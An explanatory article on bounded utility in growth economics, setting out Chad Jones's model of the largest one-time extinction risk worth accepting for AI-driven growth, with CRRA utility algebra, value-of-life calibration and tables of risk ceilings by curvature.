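# Bounded utility and the limit on extinction risk worth taking for AI-driven growth

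## Consumption, utility and the value of staying alive

In the economics of growth, bounded utility is the assumption that the value of a year of life has an upper limit, however much a person consumes. Advanced AI might automate invention and make everyone far richer, but it might also kill everyone. The assumption matters for deciding how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for that wealth.

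In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023), a Stanford economist who studies why economies grow, turned that question into a small set of equations. In his main scenario, AI raises growth from 2% a year, roughly the American average of the past 150 years, to 10%, so living standards double about every seven years instead of every 35. But there is also a one-time chance that every human dies when people start to use the AI. In a talk transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), he called this the Oppenheimer question, after the film scene in which physicists work out whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere and report that the chance is really small. Jones wanted to know how small the chance of extinction must be for the growth to be worth the risk.

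He uses the equations to find out which assumptions drive the answer, and he does not claim to settle the matter, since nobody can measure some of the quantities. He also thinks that the world in which AI could raise living standards the most is the one in which it seems most likely to be lethal. The gains and the danger may come at different times, though. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that tasks which resist automation will probably delay the large gains, while a malicious user could do great damage much earlier by attacking one weak point, such as the financial system or a virology lab. The 2023 scenario leaves this out and has the danger come once, at the start, followed by faster growth for the survivors.

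### The shape of utility

Economists use utility as a common scale for weighing higher consumption against death. Flow utility, u(c), is the value of living one year at consumption c. Consumption is the inflation-adjusted value of what a person uses up in a year. If we set today's American average to 1, c = 2 means consuming twice that average.

Marginal utility is the extra utility from a little more consumption. It falls as people get richer. The first thousand dollars of income keep a person alive, while the last thousand might buy a third iPhone, to use an example from the talk. When an outcome is uncertain, economists calculate expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

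How quickly marginal utility falls matters here, and the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) family of utility functions describes it with a single number, γ. In this family, marginal utility at consumption c equals c to the power −γ. The number γ, called the curvature (and written θ or η in some papers), is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by one percent. If γ is 1, doubling consumption halves marginal utility. If γ is 2, doubling cuts it to a quarter, and if γ is 3, to an eighth. If γ were zero, marginal utility would not fall at all, and a billionaire would enjoy an extra dollar as much as a beggar would.

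Curvature also measures caution about money. Suppose a coin toss would permanently double your consumption on heads and cut it by some fraction on tails. With γ = 1, you would accept a cut of up to one half. With γ = 2, you would accept up to a third, and with γ = 3, up to about 24%. These fractions are the same for rich and poor people, which is what "constant relative" means in "constant relative risk aversion".

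Adding up marginal utility over consumption gives the utility function. For γ = 1, this is the natural logarithm, log c, which economists call log utility. For any other γ, it is c^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

### Why death requires a level as well

These formulas determine the shape of the utility function but not its height. Adding 10 to the utility of every level of consumption doesn't change marginal utility, and in most of economics it doesn't change anyone's choices either. A household deciding how much to save, or an investor choosing between shares and bonds, is comparing one possible life with another, so the extra 10 is added to both and cancels out.

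It does not cancel when one of the outcomes is death. Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, worked through the simplest case. A person survives with probability p and then enjoys utility a(c). Otherwise the person dies, and consumption no longer means anything, so Rosen gives death some constant utility M. Expected utility is then

p·a(c) + (1 − p)·M.

Subtracting M from the utility of both states removes the second term without changing the ranking of any gambles. Expected utility is then p·u(c), where p is the survival probability and u(c) is the difference in utility between living at consumption c and being dead. Setting the utility of death to zero is therefore only a normalization. How much better life is than death still matters, because p multiplies that entire difference.

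The raw CRRA formula gets this height badly wrong when γ is above one. With γ = 2 it reduces to −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption. Taken literally, every life would be worse than death, and growing richer would only make it less bad. The remedy is to add a constant, written ū:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) if γ is not 1, and u(c) = ū + log c if γ is 1.

The constant ū has to be large enough to make life better than death. When γ exceeds one, ū is also the upper limit on flow utility, however high consumption rises.

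Jones takes this way of valuing lives from earlier work, including Rosen's article and *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, which Jones wrote with Robert Hall in 2007. The 2007 paper used the same constant to explain why richer societies devote a growing share of their spending to health. Another car adds less and less to a year, while an additional year of life keeps its full value. Many earlier studies had left the constant out, so they could only use values of γ between zero and one.

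### What a year of life is worth

To find ū, economists need some evidence of how people trade money against survival. The link is the value of a life-year, v. A year of life at consumption c yields u(c) units of utility. Dividing by marginal utility, u′(c), turns those units into money, and dividing again by c expresses the money as a multiple of a year's consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c).

If v is 6, a year of life is worth six years of consumption. With CRRA utility, v is ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ), or ū + log c in the log case.

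Economists can estimate the value of a life from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. If 10,000 workers each want $1,000 more a year to accept an additional one-in-10,000 chance of dying on the job, together they receive $10 million, and on average one more of them dies. The value of a "statistical life" is therefore $10 million. This figure adds up what workers are paid for many small risks, and is not a sum for which any of them has agreed to die.

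Jones starts from that figure of $10 million, for a 40-year-old who might live 40 more years, which makes a year of life worth about $250,000. Annual consumption per person in his calibration is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth a little over 6 times a year's consumption. He rounds this ratio to 6 and uses it as today's value of v, written v₀, in nearly all his results.

Prices and incomes have risen since, but v₀ is still close to 6. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, lists $13.7 million for 2024. Consumption per person that year was $58,499, according to FRED's *Per Capita Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2025), a series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Over 40 remaining years of life, these figures put v₀ at about 5.9. The figures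 in Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, give a lower value because they combine 2023 consumption of about $56,000 with the same $10 million value of life, a round figure that lags behind official ones. A remaining life is then worth about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 per life-year over 40 years.

The division by 40 is rougher than the inputs because it counts a year at age 79 as worth the same today as the current year. If people discount later years by 1% annually, the $10 million is spread over the equivalent of about 33 full years, and v₀ rises to about 7.6. Expected growth lowers v₀, since richer future years account for more of the total and leave less for the current one. Six is a reasonable middle figure, though 5 or 8 would also be defensible.

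v₀ determines ū for each γ. With today's consumption equal to 1, marginal utility today is also 1, so flow utility today must be 6 for every γ. This makes ū equal to 6 for log utility, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

| Curvature γ | Flow utility u(c) | Utility today | Utility if consumption doubles | Value of a life-year if consumption doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 6 | 6.69 | 6.7 |
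| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 6 | 6.50 | 13 |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6 | 6.375 | 25.5 |

Doubling consumption for a year adds between 0.375 and 0.69 units of utility, compared with the 6 units that the year itself provides. The doubling is worth about 42 extra days of life at today's standard of living if γ is 1, about 30 days if γ is 2 and about 23 days if γ is 3. This gain is already fairly modest for a doubling of income, as much because of v₀ as because of curvature.

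The last column shows that as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, slowly under log utility and steeply at higher γ. For people who have less, it is worth fewer. At half of today's American average, v is about 5.3 for γ = 1, 2.5 for γ = 2 and 1.1 for γ = 3. Jones infers that people in poor countries, and poor people in rich ones, would accept a larger risk of death for a given proportional rise in living standards.

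### The rule for adopting AI

In Jones's model, a social planner, an imaginary official, chooses the option with the larger expected total welfare. For each future year, the planner multiplies each person's flow utility by the number of people alive, then adds up the results, giving later years less weight. Births enlarge the future population and deaths shrink it, so the rate at which future welfare loses weight, called the effective discount rate, is pure time preference minus the birth rate plus the death rate.

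Let W₀ be total welfare without AI and W_AI total welfare with AI, provided humanity survives. Let δ be the one-time probability of extinction. If everyone dies, welfare is zero from then on, because death is the zero of the scale. Expected welfare with AI is therefore (1 − δ) times W_AI, and the planner should adopt the technology if

(1 − δ)·W_AI > W₀.

In words: adopt if welfare with AI, scaled down by the chance of surviving to enjoy it, is still greater than welfare without AI. The two sides are equal at one particular probability, the risk ceiling:

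δ* = 1 − W₀/W_AI.

Below δ* the gamble raises expected welfare, and above it the gamble lowers it.

Suppose that AI immediately and permanently doubled everyone's consumption, that consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, and that lifespans and population did not change. The ceiling would then depend only on the flow utilities in the table, because population size and the discount rate would affect both sides equally and cancel. With γ = 2 the ceiling is 1 − 6/6.5, or 7.7%. Log utility gives 10.4%, and γ = 3 gives 5.9%. If a year of life were worth only one year's consumption instead of six, the ceiling at γ = 2 would rise to 33%, even though only the level of utility would change and marginal utility would be the same at every level of consumption. Other ways of choosing the zero point can also move the ceiling a long way.

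In the planner's calculation, total welfare is proportional to the number of people, so an event that is certain to kill a tenth of humanity is exactly as bad as a 10% chance of killing everyone. The two are also alike for a single person, who has a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse than the number of deaths alone would imply, and that giving weight to this feeling could lower the acceptable risk.

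A planner who gives everyone the same consumption and the same γ also has no disagreements to settle. In practice, particular people make the decisions about AI, and their preferences may be unusual. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones remarks that entrepreneurs who design these systems may tolerate more risk than the average person. The ceiling describes what would be best for the group under the stated preferences, not what companies will do.

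The rule also considers only two options, adopting AI now or never adopting it, although a real society could wait and spend money on making the technology safer. Jones accepts that delay may be the better choice as long as it reduces the danger. His calculation then applies to the risk that remains once further delay no longer helps.

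## Why utility has an upper limit when curvature exceeds one

Adding up marginal utility shows why flow utility never reaches ū when γ is above one. Suppose consumption rises from today's average, 1, to some higher level c. At each level x along the way, a little more consumption adds utility at the rate x^(−γ). The integral of that rate from 1 to c is the whole gain:

∫₁ᶜ x^(−γ) dx = (1 − c^(1−γ)) / (γ − 1).

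If γ is above one, the exponent 1 − γ is negative, so c^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero as c grows. The gain therefore approaches but never exceeds 1/(γ − 1). This limit is 2 units of utility for γ = 1.5, 1 unit for γ = 2 and half a unit for γ = 3.

Utility can rise with every doubling of consumption and still have a finite limit. With γ = 2, raising consumption from 1 to 2 adds half a unit of utility. Going from 2 to 4 involves twice as much extra consumption, but marginal utility is only a quarter as high, so it adds a quarter of a unit. The next doublings add an eighth and a sixteenth, and the total gain never passes 1. For other values of γ, each doubling adds 2^(1−γ) times as much as the one before.

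In this family, utility has an upper limit only if marginal utility falls by more than half whenever consumption doubles. At γ = 1 it falls by exactly half, so every doubling adds the same amount of utility and the total has no limit. Marginal utility also shrinks towards zero at γ = 0.5, but too slowly to produce a limit, since each doubling adds about 41% more utility than the last.

Marginal utility today is 1, so one unit of utility is worth a year of today's consumption, with every dollar valued at today's marginal utility. With γ = 2, infinite consumption can add at most one unit to each year of life, which is $40,000 in Jones's calibration. The maximum is $20,000 with γ = 3 and $80,000 with γ = 1.5.

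### How quickly consumption approaches the limit

Adding the largest possible gain to today's flow utility, v₀, gives the upper limit:

ū = v₀ + 1/(γ − 1).

With v₀ = 6, infinite consumption would raise flow utility by a third if γ is 1.5, a sixth if γ is 2, and a twelfth if γ is 3. Ignoring discounting, a person with γ = 2 would be indifferent between six years of infinite consumption and seven years of consumption at today's average American level.

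Most of this gain comes early. At consumption c, flow utility is c^(1−γ)/(γ − 1) below its upper limit ū, so each doubling of consumption closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, 1 − 2^(−(γ−1)).

| Curvature γ | Largest possible gain | Upper limit ū | Share of the remaining gap closed by each doubling | Rise in consumption that captures 90% of the gain | Rise that captures 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
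| 1.5 | 2 | 8 | 29% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 50% | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 75% | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |

At 10% growth a year, consumption rises tenfold in about 23 years. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that such growth would be "just as good as a singularity", which in these models means a jump to infinite consumption. How close the two are depends on γ and on how heavily the planner discounts future welfare. At the 2% annual discount rate in Jones's baseline, steady 10% growth delivers 71% of the welfare gain from an immediate singularity if γ is 1.5, 83% if γ is 2 and 91% if γ is 3. Both gains are measured against consumption that stays at today's level forever.

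Ordinary growth also raises utility toward the limit, but more slowly. At 2% a year, the tenfold rise takes about 115 years. By the same measure, 2% growth delivers half of the singularity's gain at γ = 2. A society that expects to keep growing without AI would therefore gain less from a singularity than the table suggests, because part of the benefit would have come anyway, only later.

### Other ways of writing the function

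Many papers have no ū in their formula and subtract 1 in the numerator instead:

u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ).

*Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026), a paper about random error in people's choices between gambles, uses the utility function (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ). Splitting the fraction in two gives 1/(γ − 1) + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), which is Jones's formula with ū equal to 1/(γ − 1). Utility is then zero at c = 1. This is harmless for gambles over money. But if death also has utility zero and c = 1 is today's American average, the formula implies that the average American's life is no better than death.

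Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the same version to weigh faster growth against extinction after an AI takeover. They avoid the problem by changing the unit of consumption, so that c = 1 is a subsistence minimum below which a person dies and today's consumption is some multiple of it. The upper limit is again 1/(γ − 1). At γ = 2 this is 1, compared with Jones's 7, but utility today is lower as well. If people now consume seven times the subsistence minimum, utility today is 6/7, and infinite consumption would raise it by a sixth, as in Jones's version.

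The two formulas agree when the subsistence level in one equals the consumption level at which utility is zero in the other. With v₀ = 6 and γ = 2, Jones's utility function is zero at a seventh of today's consumption, or about $5,700 a year. That level is about $2,500 for γ = 1.5 and $11,100 for γ = 3. Jones derives these figures from a value of life based on the wages that dangerous jobs pay. An economist who starts from a subsistence level instead has to check what value of life it implies.

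*Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) uses a third version of utility, −c^(−(γ−1)), which is always negative and rises towards zero as c grows. This version works well for the article's question of how much a nation should save, because that choice does not affect whether anyone lives or dies.

The number at which utility levels off means little by itself. The largest possible gain in utility, as a fraction of the utility people already have from being alive, limits the extinction risk worth taking. This fraction is 1/((γ − 1)·v₀), and it stays the same in any version of the utility function that sets the utility of death to zero and matches the same v₀.

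### A limit without satiation

With CRRA utility, people are never satiated, even when their utility has an upper limit, because marginal utility stays above zero at every finite level of consumption. Someone with a thousand times today's consumption would still take more if it came without risk, but would gain very little from it.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) wrote that enjoyment might stop rising once a nation has a certain amount of capital, or might rise forever towards a finite limit. He called the highest obtainable level "Bliss" in both cases. He dismissed the possibility that enjoyment could rise to infinity because he held that economic causes alone could never produce more than a finite amount. This is closer to an assertion than an argument, but it shows that bounded utility is an old assumption in economics.

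Ramsey's rule is that a nation's saving, multiplied by marginal utility, should equal the gap between Bliss and present enjoyment. In his numerical illustration, a family reaches Bliss at £5,000 a year and then has no reason to save for more. A family on £500 should save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

With CRRA utility and γ above one, a nation always has a reason to save, however rich it becomes. Dividing the gap between current utility and its upper limit by marginal utility gives c/(γ − 1), so the nation should save 1/γ of its income, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also finds for a planner who gives future and present welfare equal weight. At γ = 2, that means saving as much as it consumes. For a person with γ = 2, going from current to infinite consumption is always worth one more year of current consumption, valued at current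 marginal utility. As people get richer, they come closer to the limit only when the remaining gap is compared with the value of staying alive.

All this assumes that the limit is fixed. Ramsey allowed that future inventions might raise Bliss, and the economist Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, gives a good reason to expect that they will. Unlimited quantities of everything available in London in 1500 would probably be worth less to a typical person than a sufficient quantity of what is available there in 2025. Utility could then have an upper limit at every date, with new products raising it over time. Because much of AI-driven growth would come from invention, a model with a fixed ū may undervalue that growth.

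### Why life grows dearer relative to goods

The value of a life-year, v(c) = ū·c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ − 1), rises with consumption. The last term soon becomes unimportant, so v grows roughly in proportion to c^(γ−1), which is the square root of consumption for γ = 1.5, consumption itself for γ = 2 and its square for γ = 3. At ten times today's consumption, v is about 23, 69 and 650 respectively, compared with 6 now.

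Very little of this increase comes from life getting better. With γ = 2, a tenfold rise in consumption lifts flow utility from 6 to 6.9, or 15%, while a year's consumption valued at marginal utility, u′(c)·c, falls to a tenth of its former level. People would give up far more goods for an extra year because additional goods add very little to their utility.

The dollar value of a life-year rises even faster, because each year's consumption is also larger. In the same example, a life-year worth $240,000 today would be worth about $27.6 million. Hall and Jones show that the growth rate of this dollar value approaches γ times the growth rate of consumption, from above. They also point out that utility need not be CRRA for life to become more valuable relative to consumption. With any bounded utility function, the percentage gain in utility from one percent more consumption must eventually decline.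 That percentage equals 1/v, so v must eventually rise.

A society with such preferences would care more about safety as it became richer. *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016) concludes that the best rate of consumption growth for such a society may be well below the fastest feasible rate, because some technologies endanger lives while others save them.

Economists can test the prediction by measuring how much the value of a statistical life rises when income rises by 1%. It must rise by more than 1% for v to increase. At γ = 2 and today's v₀, the formula predicts about 2.2%. *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022) reviews the estimates. Comparisons between people or countries with different incomes mostly give 0.5% to 1%, which would make v constant or falling. Two earlier studies that each followed one population over time found much larger increases, of 1.5% to 2% in the United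 States between 1940 and 1980 and 3% in the Chinese city of Chengdu between 2005 and 2016.

Their own data come from Taiwan, where the estimated value of a life rose fivefold between 1982 and 1997 while household labour income rose by 60%. Taken at face value, the growth in incomes implies a figure between 2% and 5%. But workers' choice of jobs affects the risk they accept, and so the value of life inferred from it. To account for this, Hammitt and colleagues estimated how wages varied with risk in each year, calculated a value for each worker and related those values to household income. This gave a lower figure, between 0.65% and 0.91%.

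This weakens the case for the bounded model. AI would make a whole society richer over time, so studies that follow one population over time are more relevant, but there are few of them and the Taiwanese result did not hold after the correction. More studies compare people at one date, and most of them count against the model.

A rapid rise in the value of life would not show that utility was levelling off, since v can rise because marginal utility falls or because utility grows. Trammell tries to separate the two by combining the American estimates with interest rates, which reflect how fast savers expect their marginal utility to fall. On this calculation, the utility of a young American man's remaining life more than tripled between 1950 and 1980, even if he did not discount the future. Growth in real consumption implies an increase of only 29% over that period, even with log utility.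 Trammell treats the result cautiously, because people may have become more afraid of death for other reasons, or marginal utility may have fallen faster than savers expected. But if new products explain part of the increase in utility, the value of life need not keep rising as people get richer, because some inventions might raise marginal utility proportionally more than utility, which would make the value of life fall.

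## Why log utility is the boundary case

At γ = 1, marginal utility at consumption x is 1/x, so the gain from raising consumption from today's average to some higher level c is

∫₁ᶜ (1/x) dx = log c.

With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility (the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69), so enough doublings will reach any level of utility.

The formula for the largest possible gain, 1/(γ − 1), holds only when γ is above one. At γ = 1, the usual rule for integrating powers would mean dividing by zero, so calculus notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) treat this case separately.

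Log utility has no upper bound, but it rises very slowly. With v₀ = 6, flow utility is 6 + log c, and raising it from 6 to 12 takes a 403-fold rise in consumption, from $40,000 a year to about $16 million. Another 6 units would take another 403-fold rise, to about $6.5 billion a year. If consumption grows at a steady rate, log utility rises by the same amount each year, 0.1 units at 10% growth and 0.02 at 2%. Doubling today's flow utility would take 60 years at 10% growth and 300 years at 2%.

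According to the University of Oslo's *CRRA-utility* (2013), utility has only an upper limit when γ is above one, only a lower limit when γ is below one, and neither when it is logarithmic. The missing lower limit doesn't matter here because extinction counts as death, with utility zero, rather than as life with zero consumption. If a modeller instead treated extinction as consumption falling to zero, its utility would be minus infinity for every γ of one or more, and no risk of it would be acceptable.

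### Log utility as the limit of the CRRA formula

The expression log c looks nothing like c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), and setting γ to 1 in the second one means dividing by zero. The connection appears once today's flow utility is held at v₀. The constant ū is then v₀ − 1/(1−γ), and the utility function becomes

u(c) = v₀ + (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ).

As γ approaches 1, the top and bottom of the fraction both go to zero. The University of Bonn's *Logarithmic utility is a special case of CRRA utility* (2017), a one-page formula sheet, finds the limit with L'Hôpital's rule, which replaces the top and bottom of such a fraction with their derivatives. The steps are:

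1. Write c^(1−γ) as e^((1−γ)·log c).
2. Differentiate the top with respect to γ, which gives −log c · e^((1−γ)·log c).
3. Differentiate the bottom, which gives −1.
4. Divide, which gives log c · e^((1−γ)·log c). As γ approaches 1, the exponential approaches 1 and log c remains.

At any given level of consumption, flow utility moves smoothly towards 6 + log c as γ approaches one from either side. The constant ū, however, does not approach its log-utility value of 6, and is 106 at γ = 1.01 and −94 at γ = 0.99. These large values don't affect anyone's choices, because the other term in the formula is just as large and has the opposite sign.

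When γ falls below 1, ū also changes meaning, from the upper limit on utility to the utility of consuming nothing. If γ is less than 5/6, ū is positive, so a year of life with no consumption would be better than death, which is hard to believe. At exactly 5/6, ū is zero, and this is the only γ at which the older studies that left out the constant would have valued a life-year at six years of consumption.

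How well log utility approximates its neighbours depends on the product (γ − 1)·log c. When that product is small, the gain is roughly

log c · (1 − (γ − 1)·log c / 2).

A tenfold rise in consumption raises utility by 2.28 units at γ = 1.01, compared with 2.30 under log utility. But for any γ other than one, log utility becomes a poor approximation when consumption rises enough.

### What changes at γ = 1

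Suppose AI immediately and permanently multiplied everyone's consumption by 55, with all else as in the earlier example of a doubling. Jones uses the number 55 in an example with log utility. For comparison, he notes that American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, and that American living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed countries.

With v₀ = 6, the risk ceiling is g / (6 + g), where g is the gain in flow utility. The table compares the 55-fold rise with infinite consumption.

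| Curvature γ | Gain from a 55-fold rise | Risk ceiling for a 55-fold rise | Gain from infinite consumption | Risk ceiling for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.93 | 45.1% | infinite | 100% |
| 0.99 | 4.09 | 40.5% | infinite | 100% |
| 1 | 4.01 | 40.0% | infinite | 100% |
| 1.01 | 3.93 | 39.6% | 100 | 94.3% |
| 1.1 | 3.30 | 35.5% | 10 | 62.5% |
| 1.5 | 1.73 | 22.4% | 2 | 25.0% |
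| 2 | 0.98 | 14.1% | 1 | 14.3% |

For the 55-fold rise in consumption, the ceiling falls by about half a percentage point for each 0.01 added to γ, on both sides of γ = 1. For any other finite rise, the ceiling also passes through γ = 1 without a jump, though the size of the step differs.

With infinite consumption, the ceiling is 100% for every γ up to and including one, so any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Above one, the ceiling is 1/(1 + (γ − 1)·v₀), which is below 100%. The ceiling is still continuous at γ = 1, because this formula approaches 100% as γ falls towards one, but it has a kink there. It is flat up to γ = 1 and then falls, at first by about six percentage points for each 0.01 increase in γ.

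The limit on acceptable extinction risk disappears abruptly when γ falls to one. The largest possible gain in utility is 100 units at γ = 1.01 and 1,000 units at γ = 1.001, but there is no largest gain at γ = 1. If γ is above one, some risks of extinction are too high to accept for any amount of consumption, whereas if γ is one or less, a large enough rise in consumption can justify any risk short of certainty.

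Infinite utility also leaves the planner unable to compare risks. If survivors will enjoy infinite consumption and γ is one or less, expected utility is infinite whether the chance of extinction is 99% or 1%. The planner would have no reason to pay anything to reduce the risk from 99% to 1%. This indifference is a failure of the method and is hard to read as a considered judgement about risk.

Under log utility, the ceiling on acceptable extinction risk approaches 100% only for enormous gains in consumption. The ceiling is log c/(6 + log c), which reaches 50% when consumption rises 403-fold, 90% when it rises by a factor of about 3 × 10²³, and 99% when it rises by a factor of about 10²⁵⁸.

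### A limit too distant to matter

When γ is just above 1, utility has an upper limit, but consumption would have to rise enormously before the limit mattered much. Reaching half of the largest possible utility gain requires consumption to rise by a factor of 2^(1/(γ−1)). That factor is only 2 for γ = 2 and 4 for γ = 1.5, but it is 1,024 for γ = 1.1 and 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, for γ = 1.01. An economy growing at 10% a year would need almost 700 years to grow by that last factor.

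Even if consumption rises a millionfold, far more than in the 55-fold case, the risk ceiling is similar for utility functions with and without an upper limit when γ is close to 1. The ceiling is 71.2% at γ = 0.99, 69.7% for log utility and 68.3% at γ = 1.01. Utility has an upper limit at γ = 1.01, but the millionfold rise delivers only 13% of the largest possible gain in utility.

How close a society is to its maximum utility depends on the order in which one takes two limits. A society with consumption c has captured a share 1 − c^(1−γ) of the largest possible gain. This share approaches 100% if consumption grows forever while γ stays fixed above one, but it approaches zero if γ falls towards one while consumption stays fixed. The risk ceiling approaches 100% in either order. But a statement such as "utility is bounded, so rich people have little left to gain" is safe only when γ is well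 above one.

Growiec and Prettner rely on the same fact in one of their calculations. Their algorithm did not converge for log utility, so they used γ = 1.0001 instead. This replaced an unbounded function with a bounded one, but consumption would have to rise by a factor of about 10³⁰¹⁰ to produce half of the largest possible gain in utility. The replacement therefore makes no practical difference at any relevant level of consumption.

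Levy (2024), in *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1*, takes a similar view of paradoxes in choices about wealth. He argues that any utility function that is unbounded above or below leads to strange choices, but that these may not matter if they involve amounts of wealth nobody could have. When he restricts wealth to realistic amounts, he finds that γ outside the range 0.75 to 1.15 implies choices that very few people would make.

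That range includes values on both sides of the boundary. For the 55-fold rise in consumption, the risk ceiling falls steadily from 53% at γ = 0.75 to 33% at γ = 1.15. For infinite consumption, it is 100% up to γ = 1 and then drops to 53% at γ = 1.15. Whether utility is bounded matters a great deal there only because the rise in consumption is infinite. If physical limits keep consumption below, say, a million times today's level, the value of γ still matters, but whether it is above or below 1 has no special significance. Real preferences also may not have a constant γ. If γ rises slowly with consumption, utility could look logarithmic today and still level off later.

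### The boundary in time

Welfare can also become infinite without a singularity. If growth never stops, the planner adds up utility over infinitely many years, and the total may be infinite even though consumption is finite in every year. Whether this happens depends on γ, the growth rate g and the effective discount rate ρ.

With log utility, flow utility t years from now is 6 + gt. It rises in a straight line, while the weight that the planner gives to year t, e^(−ρt), shrinks exponentially. The total is

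∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt)·(6 + gt) dt = 6/ρ + g/ρ²,

which is finite for any growth rate as long as ρ is positive. With ρ = 2%, welfare is 350 if consumption grows by 2% a year and 550 if it grows by 10%. The risk ceiling for moving from the slower growth to the faster is 1 − 350/550, or 36%, close to the 35% that Jones finds at γ = 1.01.

With γ below one, the consumption term in flow utility, c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), grows exponentially too, at the rate (1−γ)g. Its discounted total is

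1 / ((1−γ)·(ρ − (1−γ)g)),

and this is finite only if ρ is greater than (1−γ)g. When the two are equal, the discounted value of this term is the same in every future year, and adding it up forever gives infinity. The University of Copenhagen's *The basic representative agent model* (2016), a chapter of lecture notes on saving and growth, proves the condition and adds that for γ of one or more any positive ρ is enough.

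For γ above one, the Copenhagen notes allow ρ to be slightly negative, but they leave out the constant ū. A planner weighing extinction risk has to keep ū, and a positive ū in every future year adds up to infinity unless ρ is above zero.

Economists who study growth usually assume that the condition holds. In his MIT lectures, *Economic Growth Lectures 5 and 6*, Acemoglu (2016) first requires time preference to exceed population growth, which keeps welfare finite in an economy without growth per person. He then says that sustained growth requires a stronger assumption. According to teaching notes from Reed College (2019), without the condition a household would save an extremely high share of its income, because small proportional changes in the very distant future could matter more to it than large changes now.

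Welfare that is finite at ordinary growth rates can become infinite once AI speeds growth up. Welfare is infinite if γ is at or below 1 − ρ/g. With ρ = 2% and growth of 2%, this threshold is zero, so every positive γ gives finite welfare. At 10% growth the threshold is 0.8, and at 30% it is 0.93. As growth increases without limit, the threshold approaches one, the boundary for a singularity.

Growiec and Prettner's results for γ = 0.7 suggest how often this would happen. They assume that AI either causes immediate extinction or raises annual growth from 1.75% to between 5% and 40%, and they try discount rates from 0.2% to 5%. Of their 20 combinations of growth and discount rates, only three have a risk ceiling below 100%. In 12 others, welfare is infinite with AI and finite without it, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. One of these 12, with 10% growth and a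 3% discount rate, lies exactly on the boundary.

In the remaining five combinations, all with a discount rate of 0.2%, welfare is infinite with or without AI, so the planner cannot compare the two. But if AI is certain to cause extinction at some later date, welfare at the same discount rate is finite with AI and infinite without it, so the planner rejects AI even if extinction is a million years away. Small changes to the scenario thus take the planner from being unable to choose to rejecting AI outright, which is a good reason to distrust results that depend on infinite welfare.

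With log utility, the ceiling is below 100% for all 20 combinations, ranging from 5.5% to 91%. These ceilings are lower than they would be with v₀ = 6, because Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that v₀, today's flow utility, is about 10.8.

In these results, a more patient planner accepts more extinction risk under log utility but less when γ = 1.5. At 40% growth, cutting the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the highest acceptable risk from 41% to 91% under log utility, but lowers it from 0.30% to 0.08% at γ = 1.5. With log utility, the gap in utility between a faster-growing society and a slower one keeps widening. If the faster society grows five times as fast, its flow utility eventually approaches five times that of the slower one, so a very patient planner would accept a risk of nearly 80%. When γ is above one, utility in both societies approaches the same upper limit. The advantage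 of growing faster is then temporary, and a very patient planner would accept almost no extinction risk for it.

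## The largest one-time extinction risk that unlimited consumption can justify

Infinite consumption is the most that AI could offer through consumption alone. Suppose that everyone who survives gets it from the first day, and that without AI consumption would stay at today's level forever. Flow utility is then ū every year with AI and v₀ every year without it. Population and discounting cancel again, so the planner should adopt AI if

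(1 − δ)·ū > v₀.

The ceiling is therefore 1 − v₀/ū, the share of the highest possible utility that people do not yet have. This is true of any utility function with an upper limit. In the CRRA family, ū equals v₀ + 1/(γ − 1), and substituting that gives

δ* = 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)·v₀).

With v₀ = 6, this gives the earlier ceilings of 62.5% for γ = 1.1, 25% for γ = 1.5 and 14.3% for γ = 2. For γ = 3, the ceiling is 7.7%.

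At γ = 2, a year of life is worth v₀ = 6 units of utility today and 7 with infinite consumption. A one-in-seven chance of extinction reduces the expected utility of infinite consumption from 7 to 6, which leaves the planner no better off than today. The planner therefore accepts extinction odds of at most 1 to 6. In general, the limit is 1 to (γ − 1)·v₀, or 1 to 3 at γ = 1.5 and 1 to 12 at γ = 3.

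No finite path of consumption can be better than infinite consumption from the start, so the largest extinction risk worth taking is always lower for a slower or smaller boom. But permanent stagnation is the wrong alternative to compare with the boom, since living standards would probably keep growing without advanced AI.

### When the economy would have grown anyway

Jones allows for this in the second of two models in his 2023 paper, later published in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). Without AI, consumption grows forever at a rate g₀. With AI, it either grows faster or becomes infinite at once. The effective discount rate, r, is 2% in his baseline, the sum of 1% for time preference net of births and a 1% death rate. In the version used here, AI does not change the death rate. Jones also considers a version in which AI lengthens lives, which greatly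 raises the ceilings on acceptable extinction risk.

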